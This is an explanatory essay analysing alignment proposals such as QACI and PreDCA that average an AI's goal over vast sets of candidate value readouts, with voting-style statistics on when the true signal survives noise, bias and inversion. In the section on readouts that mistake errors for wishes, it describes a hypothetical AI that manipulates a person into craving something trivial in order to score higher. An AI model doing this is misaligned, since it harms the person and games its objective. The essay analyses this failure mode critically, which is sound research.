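# Averaging over many candidate readings of human values: when a weak true signal survives the noise

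## The idea of averaging over readings that are mostly meaningless

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of it starts from a description of those goals, such as a list of rules, a collection of rated examples or a written statement of principles. A small group of proposals don't use such a description. Each defines a vast number of procedures for reading values from the world, a person's brain or a trained model, and has the AI take the action that scores best on average across all of them. Nearly all of the procedures compute something unrelated to anybody's values. The proposals depend on the scores from these procedures cancelling out, so that the few correct procedures determine which action the AI takes.

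The clearest example is QACI, a 2023 proposal by Tamsin Leake. In a dialogue explaining its mathematics, Leake writes that "hopefully the 'signal' from our aligned scoring functions beats out the 'noise'" from readings taken at the wrong place. Leake offers no calculation at that point to support this. Whether the signal outweighs the noise is largely a statistical question, and one can answer much of it without first settling what human values are.

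### Why anyone would average

The obvious alternative is to write the values down, as the AI company Anthropic does for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the character and priorities that the company wants the models to have, and the company uses the document in training. Askell and colleagues expect the text to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in certain cases. They also expect that some of it will probably look misguided later, perhaps "deeply wrong in retrospect", and they intend to revise it. A company that keeps training new models can work that way, but Leake is considering an AI that receives a fixed mathematical goal, returns a single action and halts, so nobody can revise the goal afterwards.

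Another route is to infer the values from what people do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this is hard. It treats a person's behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even an observer who could predict it perfectly in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that yields exactly the same behaviour. Whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

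A preference for simple explanations does not help much, since some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. In another, the person wants, at each moment, exactly what they happen to do. In a third, the person hates everything they do and always fails to avoid it. Any sensible account of someone's values and biases also has a mirror image, with both the values and the planner reversed, that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. These results are partly informal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and a contrived language could make the true account the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add normative assumptions that no observation can supply.

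If an average gives the true reward function and its exact opposite the same weight, the two cancel and every action scores zero. Averaging alone therefore cannot recover the true reward function from behaviour. The set of procedures, or their weights, must favour the true function over its opposite.

A third route is to describe the values indirectly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* starts from the idea that a person's preferences probably have no simple specification, and defines the value of a possible world as how good the person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. Christiano (2012) turned this kind of idea into a precise goal in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. To his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it adequately solved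 the problem of controlling AI.

A definition of this sort still has to pick out "the person" in a physical world that has no labels. A brain is an arrangement of particles, and a text on a disk is a pattern of magnetization that means something only under the right decoding. Some possible programs should find the right brain or file and decode it properly, but nobody can identify them in advance. We can still define the set of all programs, or all programs up to some length. That set very likely contains correct programs, but it also contains an enormous amount of junk.

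### Terms, and what drowning is

A *candidate readout* is a procedure that takes a state of the world, a brain or a model and returns a score for each possible action. It is an *informative readout* if its scores depend on what the intended people value, and a *meaningless readout* if they don't. An example of a meaningless readout would be a program that decodes the wrong stretch of a disk and treats the result as a scoring rule.

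Each readout has a *weight*, its share of the average, and all the weights sum to 1. Many proposals set the weights by a simplicity prior, a rule that gives shorter programs more weight and usually halves it, or more than halves it, for each extra bit of length. The *average score* of an action *a* is then

S(*a*) = w₁s₁(*a*) + w₂s₂(*a*) + w₃s₃(*a*) + …

where w₁ is the weight of readout 1, s₁(*a*) is the score that it gives to action *a*, and so on through the set. The AI takes the action for which S is highest.

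This sum has two parts, the terms from informative readouts and the terms from meaningless ones. *Drowning* occurs when the meaningless part decides which action ranks first, even though the informative part is present. A drowned average can still rank the right action first by luck, and with only two actions it will do so about half the time.

Two other failures can produce an equally bad action, and they need different fixes. One is that the set contains no correct readout. Suppose that every program in it assumes people choose what best serves their goals, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that human errors are often systematic, and under this assumption an error that someone repeats every day looks like a preference, so a smoker who keeps trying to quit is read as valuing smoking. Such readouts depend on the smoker's values, so they are informative under the definition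 above, but they get the values wrong, and removing all the noise from the average would not fix the mistake.

The other failure is poor optimisation, where the average ranks the right action first but the AI fails to find it. Leake separates this problem from that of making the mathematical goal refer to the right people in the right world, and proposes working on each while assuming the other is solved. Drowning is a problem with the goal, so a better optimiser would only find the wrong action more reliably.

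### A small election

The simplest case has two actions, A and B, and 100 readouts with one equal vote each. Ten readouts are informative and always vote for the right action. Each of the other 90 votes is an independent, fair coin flip. If another coin flip breaks ties, the right action wins about 85% of the time.

Ten sure votes do this well against 90 random ones because the random votes mostly cancel. In 90 coin flips, one side typically leads by around the square root of 90, or 9.5 votes. The ten informative readouts all vote for the correct side, so they lose only when the random votes favor the wrong side by more than 10.

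Now take 10,000 readouts, of which 100 are informative. Their share has fallen from 10% to 1%, and one might expect the result to be much worse. In fact the right action still wins about 84% of the time. The 9,900 coin flips typically produce a lead of about 99.5 votes, and the informative readouts supply 100, so the contest is nearly the same as before. What matters is the number of informative readouts against the square root of the total (the general formula, which also covers unequal weights, builds on the same comparison). A few more cases show the pattern:

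| Readouts in total | Informative | Informative share | Chance that the right action wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 84% |

When 10 of 10,000 readouts are informative, the right action wins only slightly more often than chance, and when it does win, it is usually because of the random readouts. When 1,000 of a million are informative, the share is still 0.1%, but the right action wins about as often as it does with 100 of 10,000. The best argument for the averaging proposals is that a tiny share of informative readouts is no objection in itself, provided that the set is large enough and the noise behaves like coin flips.

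The same arithmetic appears in the theory of voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem on voters who judge independently and are each right more than half the time. As their number grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. A readout drawn at random from the 100 in the example is right 55% of the time, and one drawn from the set with 100 informative readouts in 10,000 is right 50.5% of the time. In the 1940s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose studied the statistics of majority voting, including the square roots that arise when most people vote at random. Uzunova (2021), in *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd*, argues that he had much more than voting in mind, and developed his measure of voting power to deal with acute social issues of the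 Cold War.

### Six conditions

The hopeful argument behind the averaging proposals is that if the following six conditions hold, the average ranks the right action first or close to first. Each condition can fail on its own, and the election with 100 readouts gives a rough idea of how much worse the ranking gets when one does.

1. Informative readouts hold enough weight. Counting them is not enough when weights differ. Under a simplicity prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a correct program 20 bits longer than a meaningless one gets about a millionth of its weight. Readouts that track people's values with the sign reversed, like the mirror images above, count against the total.

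2. Meaningless readouts favour no action in common. Suppose that each of the 90 coins lands on the wrong action 60% of the time. The right action then wins only about one election in five.

3. The errors of meaningless readouts are independent. If the 90 come in nine families of ten near-copies, and each family flips a single coin, the right action's chance drops from 85% to about 62%, even though none of the coins is biased.

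4. No readout is much louder than the rest. A loud readout is one whose scores differ from action to action by far more than other readouts' scores do. Give one of the coin-flippers 50 votes and its coin decides practically every election. Leake suggests two possible repairs, which are to count extreme scores for less or to give each scoring function a fixed budget of votes to spread over all the actions.

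5. The search over actions is not so wide that it finds lucky noise. To see the effect, change the ballot so that every readout approves or rejects each action separately. The informative readouts approve only the right action, and the others flip a fresh coin for each. Against one rival the right action wins about 93% of the time. Against a thousand rivals it wins roughly 15% of the time, because among so many wrong actions at least one usually collects an exceptional run of approvals.

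6. Nobody hostile chose the readouts. If an adversary replaces 20 of the coins with readouts that always vote for the wrong action, the right one wins about 12% of the time. Leake distinguishes "naive" errors of location from "adversarial" ones, and applies the hope about signal and noise only to the naive kind. The adversarial kind, which Leake expects to come mostly from unfriendly superintelligences elsewhere in the universe and from AI systems on Earth, is "tougher", and Leake looks to decision theory and bargaining for a defence.

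The condition that meaningless readouts share no preference deserves suspicion, because the same assumption has a poor record where people have checked it. Economists call the idea that a democracy of ignorant voters can still choose well, because the voters' mistakes balance out, the Miracle of Aggregation. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, reviewed the evidence and found that voters' errors tend to be systematic, so they compound. Some of his evidence judges the public against the opinions of economists, which is a disputable standard. His essay for Cato Unbound, *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), cites a plainer case, a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the US federal budget and only 14% named Social Security, which is one of the largest. Random guesses would not concentrate on the same wrong answer like this. Computer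 programs are not voters, so the survey cannot show that meaningless readouts share a preference, but it does show that the errors in a large number of ill-informed judgements need not cancel out.

Averaging can sometimes survive a shared lean. Caplan notes that an electorate with a slight bias towards war will still choose peace when peace is clearly the better option. But the largest lean that averaging can survive shrinks much faster than the square-root rule would suggest. With 10 informative readouts in 100, the coins can favour the wrong action up to about 55.6% of the time before they cancel the informative readouts' lead on average. With 100 in 10,000, the limit is about 50.5%, and with 1,000 in a million, it is 50.05%. Without a lean, the last two sets perform equally well.

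## Proposals that average over many candidate readouts

QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. The interval is about a week, during which a person reads a question from one computer file and saves an answer in another. The question is counterfactual because nobody actually puts it in the file. The definition specifies, in purely mathematical terms, what the person would have answered if somebody had, and that answer sets the AI's goal. Leake and Persson published the full version in 2023. The definition covers every computable universe in which the files might exist.

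### From a random file to one action

The procedure starts when someone fills a file with random data, perhaps several gigabytes, on the computer of the person who will answer. Data that long and random should occur almost nowhere else, so they can be used to locate the right moment in the right world. The person then looks at the file. In reality it contains only random data, so there is nothing to answer. If it contained a readable question instead, the person would spend the week on it and save a reply.

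To cover every world in which the file might exist, Leake and Persson use a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum algorithm. They assume that the physics of our universe is one such algorithm. They include all the machine's possible starting states and give simpler ones more weight. Later moments in a universe's history get less weight, but the weight falls only with the square of the number of computing steps. Leake rejects halving it at every step, because any world that takes a long computation to reach would then have practically no weight.

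The next step is to use a pair of programs to find the file in a world-state, the complete condition of a universe at one moment. A decoder splits the world-state into the file and a remainder that records everything else. A rebuilder combines that remainder with a different file of the same length to produce a world with the new file in place of the old one. The pair passes if the decoder finds the new file when run on the rebuilt world. Passing pairs get more weight if they are short, run quickly, and produce worlds that share most of their past with the original.

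Leake concedes that this test is partly circular and may leave the programs too much freedom, and adds the preferences for speed and shared history to restrict them. Some bad pairs will still get through. Suppose a decoder reads the disk normally when the data begin with the same few bits as the original random file and backwards otherwise, while its rebuilder writes every new file backwards. This pair finds the right file on the right computer, passes the test for nearly every new file, and is only slightly longer and slower than a pair that always reads and writes normally. But the person in the rebuilt world opens the file and sees a question with all its bits in reverse order.

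Once a pair has located the file, the definition replaces the random data with a question such as "return a good scoring of actions" and looks for the answer in the future of the altered world, using the same kind of programs. A plain search would return whatever strings are easiest to decode, whether or not anyone wrote them. Real answers therefore include a signature, a long string that a special function computes from a seed. People must be able to run this function, but it must require more computation than the AI or any correct decoder can perform. Leake and Persson suggest it could require a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary ones. For each decoder, the definition counts only the matching worlds closest in time to the question, so that an AI built later can't easily fill the future with forged answers.

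A week is a short time to decide what a powerful AI should do, so the person may reply with an expression that calls the procedure again, with a new question and the notes so far. Repeated calls give the person many more weeks, and calls can also run in parallel. If a truck hits the person in one of the imagined weeks, the person in a later week can notice the missing answer and continue from the other answers.

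Two more files, called "observations", help identify our world. People create the first before the question file and the second after it, but before they launch the AI. The observations might contain a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code, a language model and an explanation of QACI. The definition locates both and requires the second to come after the question. It also lets the searches share some information, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the positions of particles, and counts that information only once. The shared information can't include the observations, because a decoder could then return them without finding them in any world.

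Finally, an answer counts only if it is a valid mathematical expression for a function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. A candidate readout in QACI is therefore a whole chain of guesses, and its weight is a product:

weight of a readout = weight of the universe × weight of the shared information × weights of the three file locations × share of the answers that specify this scoring function

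These products add up to less than 1, but dividing them all by their total would not change which action scores highest. In the simplest version, an action's score is the weighted average of its scores from all the readouts. No AI could compute this sum over whole universes, but Leake expects a capable AI to make good guesses about it, much as a person can guess what a friend is thinking without simulating history from the Big Bang. The AI outputs the action it expects to score highest, which could be a Linux command, and people run it. Leake thinks the command would almost certainly build and launch a second, better AI.

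### What supports the hope about noise

A search this broad finds the file in many wrong places. Leake hopes the signal will beat the noise from naive, or accidental, mislocations, such as a "Boltzmann blob", a copy of the data that forms by chance somewhere in the universe with nobody nearby to read a question. For adversarial mislocations, Leake and Persson consider replacing the plain average with a bargaining rule called Rose.

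The hope about naive mislocations rests entirely on the design. The file is long and random, the observations are rich in detail about our world, and the weights favour short, fast programs, so a correct location plausibly has more weight than most individual wrong ones. It doesn't follow that the correct locations outweigh all the wrong ones together, or that the wrong ones disagree enough to cancel. Leake and Persson don't estimate how much weight falls on informative readouts. They also report no trial of the search in a small artificial universe, although Leake uses one, Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), to explain the decoding step.

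One late change to the formula probably makes the noise worse. In an earlier draft, a question location counted for less when its answers were hard to find. Leake did not want to penalise elaborate answers, and so rescaled the answers' weights to sum to 1 at every location, hoping that finding the question would be selective enough. At a wrong location nobody writes a signed answer, so only contrived decoders find one, and the total weight of those decoders is tiny before rescaling. After rescaling, they have as much influence as the person's real answers would have at a correct location of equal weight. A location with no valid answers still contributes nothing, but the simplicity prior gives every program some weight, so contrived answers should exist almost everywhere.

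The AI's need to guess can protect the averaging from noise, though Leake doesn't use it as a defense. If the AI can't work out how a meaningless readout scores the actions, it has no reason to expect that readout to score one action above another. The readout then adds the same expected amount to every action, so it doesn't affect the AI's choice, whatever its weight. Meaningless readouts that the AI can predict are still dangerous, and the easiest to predict are short, fast programs, which also have the most weight. The AI could also predict that many readouts tend to score certain actions higher, even if it couldn't predict any one readout exactly.

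Leake lists much unfinished work. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, a distant superintelligence might produce every possible file by brute force and so take control of the search. Leake asks someone who understands physics better to look into this. The definition also doesn't protect against someone launching a dangerous AI during the imagined week, because that AI could then write the answer itself.

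In *Orthogonal* (2023), Leake announced a nonprofit research organisation of that name, with QACI as its "foremost agenda for the moment". Leake expected significant progress on alignment within months to years. Barely anyone else was working on the mathematics at the time. No revised definition, small-scale test or successor seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 version is still the one to assess.

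### Searching for an agent

QACI borrows several ideas from PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. PreDCA searches the universe for an agent, whereas QACI searches it for a string of bits. The overview *PreDCA* defines a precursor as an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by behaving differently, and the AI's user should be one. The AI determines whether the world contains a given program by considering whether the world would look different if that program had produced a different output.

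Kosoy then infers what an agent wants from how good it is at getting it. Take a utility function U, which gives a number to each way that things could turn out. Let p be the share of random policies, or ways of behaving, that would do at least as well by U as the agent's actual policy does. The agent's skill at U is g = −log₂ p, so an agent that only one random policy in 1,024 can match has a skill of 10 bits. If the shortest program for U is K bits long, the probability that the agent has this utility function is

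Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K) / p = 2^(g − K)

Each extra bit of skill doubles the weight of U, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. This excludes some silly interpretations. For example, a table scores extremely high on skill under a utility function that rewards only that exact table, but the function has to describe the table in full, so K is enormous and the weight is negligible.

The formula also deals with the mirror images that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Suppose that U is the person's true utility function, and that only one random policy in a billion serves U as well as the person does. Then practically every random policy serves the opposite of U at least as well as the person does. The person shows about 30 bits of skill at U and none at its opposite, so U gets about a billion times the weight. This works because the formula assumes that people are good at getting what they want,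 which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer has to add. The theory that the person wants nothing is harder to rule out. Under a utility function that rates everything equally, the person shows no skill, but the function takes hardly any bits to write down. U outweighs it only if the person's skill, in bits, roughly exceeds the complexity of the person's values.

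PreDCA mostly selects and does little averaging. Infinitely many programs could produce a precursor's behaviour, and the AI keeps only the one with the highest g − K. If the function that rates everything equally scores highest, none of the person's values are left. The AI then discards candidates that are causally too far from its own launch, such as someone in the next room. It also discards those whose skill lies outside the human range, which should exclude superintelligent impostors. It combines the utility functions of the remaining candidates, which Kosoy hopes will be few. The noise would be agents other than the user that pass these filters, and Leake mentions a nearby fly and the process of evolution as things to keep out. With so few candidates left, PreDCA can't rely on errors cancelling, so it depends almost entirely on the filters to remove them.

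*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) adapts PreDCA to an AI that learns a predictive model of the world and then searches explicitly for good actions. A component called the Agentometer searches that model for the computation that corresponds to the AI's operator. Another, the Utiliscope, uses almost the same formula as PreDCA to turn the result into a probability distribution over the operator's possible utility functions. But the paper's description of the action search refers to a single "good-enough utility function". If the AI instead maximised expected utility over the whole distribution, it would be truly averaging over the candidates. The function that rates everything equally would then be harmless, because it would add the same amount to every action's score.

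Other noise would be harder to remove. The three researchers warn that the Agentometer might find chess bots, evolution or thermometers, which have simpler goals than a person and could show more "intelligence" by the formula's measure. Their weights would be higher than the operator's, and adding more candidates would not help. A separate classifier therefore has to recognise the operator before the averaging starts. The researchers implemented a simple example with very few utility functions, policies and environments, but report no results. In closing notes on how their views had changed, two of them said the key difficulty was identifying agents, or even just computations, inside a world model. The third now saw the choice of priors as a big issue and wanted more empirical tests.

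### Deferring to a simulated person or to other AIs

Christiano's 2012 definition is the oldest of these proposals, and it does not average. It takes the simplest model that fits records of how a particular person responded to various inputs, and places that model in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources. The values the model eventually settles on become the AI's goal. The noise here would be a wrong model that fits the records and is simpler than the right one. More records reduce this risk, because a slightly broken model of a brain soon makes bad predictions. But the records come from ordinary life, so they can't rule out a model that behaves normally there and goes wrong in the hypothetical environment. The definition uses only one model, so no others could outvote it if it had this fault.

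*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes a fallback in case nobody can specify human values in time. The AI would follow the lead of other superintelligent AIs that may exist elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. In one version, it would work out what each of them would tell it to do if asked, and combine the instructions. The noise would be instructions from AIs with no interest in human beings. Combining many instructions makes it more likely that human values get at least some weight, because some of the AIs consulted may care about the kind of civilisation that built them. Bostrom would count only AIs that arose independently, since otherwise an AI could increase its influence by copying itself.

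A newer version replaces the instructions with trade. Our AI has a main goal, U₁, and also values the existence of some trivial object, such as a particular data file, that alien AIs can make cheaply. Bostrom calls the object a cookie. If U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make one, our AI maximises

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where γ sets the importance of the cookies (the original has a further, tiny term). The alien AIs make cookies in return for some influence over what our AI does.

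Bostrom considers a case in which the main goal has gone badly wrong and the AI maximises paperclips. It controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and γ is 0.1. If 1% of the alien AIs make cookies, U rises by 0.1%, so the AI would give up to 10⁸ galaxies to bring this about. (Bostrom's figure is 10⁹, which doesn't follow from his formula.) Suppose the alien AIs capture only 1% of that gain, only 1% of them are at all friendly to humans, and human-friendly values make up only 1% of the decision power among those. Humanity would still get about 100 galaxies, or 1,000 using Bostrom's figure.

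A hundred galaxies is a billionth of the total, but it is still worth having because galaxies can be divided. QACI's AI carries out a single action, so informative readouts with a billionth of the weight have no useful effect unless the noise is even smaller. Bostrom also assumes that the other AIs are, on balance, indifferent to humans, and that some human values are "resource-satiable", meaning that limited resources can satisfy them. He admits that the case is weaker for a theory such as hedonistic utilitarianism, under which each additional happy mind is worth as much as the last.

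Bostrom compares a mixture of goals with a mixture of prior probabilities. An AI that starts from several different priors is less likely to give a true hypothesis a probability of practically zero. But evidence can raise a true hypothesis from a billionth to near certainty, whereas no observation will raise the weight of a goal in a fixed mixture. QACI lies between the two. Its observation files act as evidence about which universe is ours, and they can remove most of the weight from universes that don't contain them. They provide no evidence against the decoder that reads new questions backwards, because that decoder still finds the original file in the right place in the right universe.

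### When averaging does better than picking

Of these proposals, only the simplest version of QACI clearly averages over a vast set of readouts, though at one stage QACI keeps only the worlds closest in time for each decoder. *Finding Goals in the World Model* would average if its AI used the whole distribution. Bostrom's alien AIs would negotiate or trade. Christiano's definition picks a single model, and PreDCA picks a program for each candidate and combines only the few candidates that survive its filters.

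Averaging the readouts and picking the heaviest one fail in different circumstances. Suppose each readout votes for one of two actions, and one correct readout has 5% of the weight while 95 million meaningless ones share the rest equally. Picking the heaviest readout gives the right action however the others vote. Averaging also gives the right action if the meaningless readouts vote at random, but it almost always fails if each of them votes for the wrong action with a probability even slightly above 52.6%.

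Now suppose that the correct readouts are a thousand slightly different programs with 0.01% of the weight each. One meaningless readout has 1%, and tens of millions of others share the remaining 89%. Picking the heaviest readout selects the meaningless one with 1%. Averaging gives the correct readouts a combined weight of 10% against that 1%, and if the contributions of the others are random, they almost cancel. QACI could well be in this position, because there are a great many ways to write a correct decoder, and a single short program that reads the wrong thing could outweigh each of them individually.

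## What makes a readout meaningless

In the election with 100 readouts, the 90 useless ones were coin flips. Readouts can be useless in other ways, some of which do far more damage. To compare them, suppose action A is right, action B is wrong, and the informative readouts have 10% of the weight. Each informative readout scores A one point above B, which puts A ahead by 0.1 in the average. The outcome then depends on the readouts with the other 90%.

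A *flat* readout gives every action the same score, as a program that returned zero for any input would. Flat readouts only shrink the gaps between the actions' average scores, so A still wins by 0.1, although an AI with a rough estimate of the average might miss such a small lead.

A *random* readout is as likely to favour B as A, independently of the others. If 90 of them share the 90%, their combined contribution is typically about 0.095 in either direction, nearly enough to overturn A's lead. If 9,000 share it, the typical contribution falls to about 0.0095, which is too small to overturn that lead.

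A *misdirected* readout tracks something real other than human values. It might follow the goals of another agent, such as a fly, whatever evolution selected for, or a side effect such as the temperature of a room. Probes that search a language model for "truth" without labelled examples can also settle on an arbitrary feature. Programs that find the same fly produce the same preferences, so splitting their weight among more programs doesn't change the result. If the fly prefers B and the remaining readouts are flat, 11% of the weight is enough to make B win. A misdirected readout can still favour the right action, since evolution and people both favour leaving a burning house. But Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as certain that human goals are not even roughly the same as evolution's. Misdirected readouts with many different targets behave like random ones if the targets' goals have nothing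 in common, but the noise then shrinks as targets are added, not as programs are added.

An *inverted* readout tracks the values of the right people but reverses them, so it subtracts from the true signal. With 10% of the weight, inverted readouts reduce A's lead to zero. They aren't strictly meaningless, because their scores depend on what people value. They are worse than meaningless readouts because they are wrong about every choice, whereas a fly's preferences are sometimes right by accident.

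### Hard cases for the definition

If a readout counts as informative whenever its scores depend on people's values, some poor readouts will qualify. Suppose a readout tracks only how much people want to avoid pain. It compares actions correctly when they differ only in pain. A set of such readouts, one for each value, might average to a fair picture of people's values, but a simplicity prior would give more weight to those with shorter programs. If the program for pain were ten bits shorter than the program for fairness, pain would get about a thousand times the weight, and the AI would accept a great deal of unfairness to prevent a little pain.

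Other readouts are right only in familiar situations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what behaviour reveals about a person's rewards if the person is rational. Even an observer who knows how the world works, and how much the person discounts the future, will find many reward functions that predict exactly the same behaviour. Start from the true reward r(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, choose any function h that gives each situation a number, and form

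r′(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h(*s*)

where β is the discount factor, the present value of one unit of reward a step later. Over a whole course of events the added terms cancel, except for −h at the starting point, which no action can change. In effect, h moves credit from one moment to another. Imagine someone who crosses a bridge every day to get to work. One reward function pays for arriving at work, and another pays for stepping onto the bridge. Both predict the same commute. If the bridge later leads somewhere else, an AI using the second function will still go to the bridge.

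*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a standard model of slightly random choice, exactly how much stays hidden when the observer sees only one environment. The observer can't detect this shifting of credit, or any change to the rewards in situations the person never reaches, such as launching a superintelligent AI. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the rewards up to a constant. Beliefs cause a similar difficulty, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible in new conditions when an observer is unsure how an agent pictures the world.

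Averaging can be useful for planning. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average over a bounded set of the reward functions that fit an expert's behaviour, and show that this amounts to planning with the reward function at the centre of the set. But the centre is not necessarily the true reward function, and its position depends on the weights. The most popular choice gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice makes some behaviours likelier than others before anyone has observed any behaviour, even though it looks neutral.

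The last hard case is a readout that treats mistakes as wishes, like the one that interprets a smoker who keeps trying to quit as valuing smoking. An AI can exploit such a readout because it can cause the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can override a person's behaviour, by anything from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery, and that assigns a small probability to the theory that people want whatever they end up pursuing. Suppose the true readout has 99% of the weight, this theory has 1%, and both score leaving the person alone at 0.80. The AI could instead make the person crave something trivial and then supply it. If the true readout scores that at 0.799 and the other readout scores it at 1, the average rises to about 0.801, so the AI does it. The bad readout can change the decision despite its small weight because the AI can search for the manipulation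 that scores highest on it.

### A reward and its opposite

All the results above on rational people assume the observer knows how wants become actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption when they split behaviour into a planner and a reward function. The policy π specifies what the person would do in every situation, and the planner p turns a reward function R into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

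"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy π fits the behaviour.

To compare pairs for simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute π by applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three absurd explanations that defeat a simplicity prior come close to that minimum, because a few instructions are enough to build each of them from π. Written as pairs, they are:

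- the planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that pays 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π

The true account is probably longer. It has to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the same number has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, both across cultures and within them, and the same person can give different answers when the order of the questions changes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any sensible account contains choices that π doesn't settle, but they don't prove this part of their case.

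An average tolerates the three absurd pairs better than a method that picks the simplest account. The zero reward is flat, and R_π and −R_π cancel each other if their weights are similar. The pair that threatens an average is the negation of the true one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

This pair differs from the true account only by two minus signs, so their lengths differ by at most a small constant, c bits.

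Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd pairs of planner and reward survive even when running time counts as part of complexity, with a small adjustment to what a planner can take as input. So we can't rely on QACI's preference for fast programs to remove them. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because we can use one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest.

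### Erased, not drowned

When an AI is unsure which reward function is correct, the policy with the best expected result is the one that does best on the average of the reward functions. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove a general version of this. This result is the best justification for averaging, but it doesn't help when R and −R are equally likely. The two cancel, and any noise then completely determines which policy is chosen.

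A drowned signal can recover when the set grows, because the noise grows only with the square root of the number of readouts. A cancelled signal can't. The table extends the earlier election, with every remaining readout flipping a fair coin:

| Readouts in total | Informative | Inverted | Chance that the right action wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 550 | 550 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 55,000 | 55,000 | 50% |
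| 10,000 | 505 | 495 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,500 | 49,500 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 49,500 | 50,500 | 15% |

A slight excess of informative readouts does become decisive in a large enough set. So does a slight excess of inverted ones.

Under a simplicity prior, the true pair and its negation can have very different weights even if they are about equally simple. Each program for the true pair has a negated counterpart at most c bits longer, and the reverse also holds. If each extra bit halves the weight, neither side can have more than 2^c times the weight of the other. That limit is a factor of two when c is 1 but about a thousand when c is 10, and with a ratio that large, almost none of the signal would cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't prove that the signal vanishes, but it gives no reason to expect the true side to be heavier. Which side is heavier could depend on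 details of the programming language, and adding readouts would only make the AI more consistent in the direction of that side.

QACI is less exposed to this problem because its readouts start from a written answer that a decoder can simply copy, while behaviour has no such plain version. A decoder could also copy the person's answer, including the signature, and add an instruction to replace every score s with 1 − s. But that instruction takes extra code. If it took ten extra bits, the inverted decoder would have about a thousandth of the weight of one that only copies.

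### Why bias is worse than noise

Human errors have structure, so we can't assume that people are rational apart from some random error. In anchoring experiments, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, a blog post on inferring values, uses a simple model in which the stated price is three-quarters the person's own valuation and one-quarter the number they just heard.

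Suppose someone values a keyboard at $20 but, when asked its worth, gives answers that vary randomly by about $5. Without an anchor, the average of 100 answers will typically be within 50 cents of $20. If they hear the number 80 before answering, the average will settle near $35, and a million answers will only make the wrong figure more precise. An observer who tries different numbers will discover that the average moves a quarter of the way from $20 toward the number, but not why. The person may value the keyboard at $20 and be misled by the number, or they may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have recently heard. Both theories fit the data equally well and take about as long to write down. More data will rule out the simpler theory that the person values the keyboard at $20 and errs only at random, but it won't decide between the other two.

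Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a version of this for someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The person perceives a success as a success with probability *u*, and a failure as a success with probability *v*. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, the person's choices are exactly those of an unbiased person in a world where it succeeds with probability

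ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

For example, someone may choose between options that work 80% and 40% of the time, notice every success, and remember half of their failures as successes. They then behave like an accurate observer whose options work 90% and 70% of the time. With *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, which is the mirror image again, the person sees every result backwards. The formula gives 20% and 60%, so the better option looks worse. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated records of each type, with up to 800 choices per record, and the classifiers were right 50% of the time.

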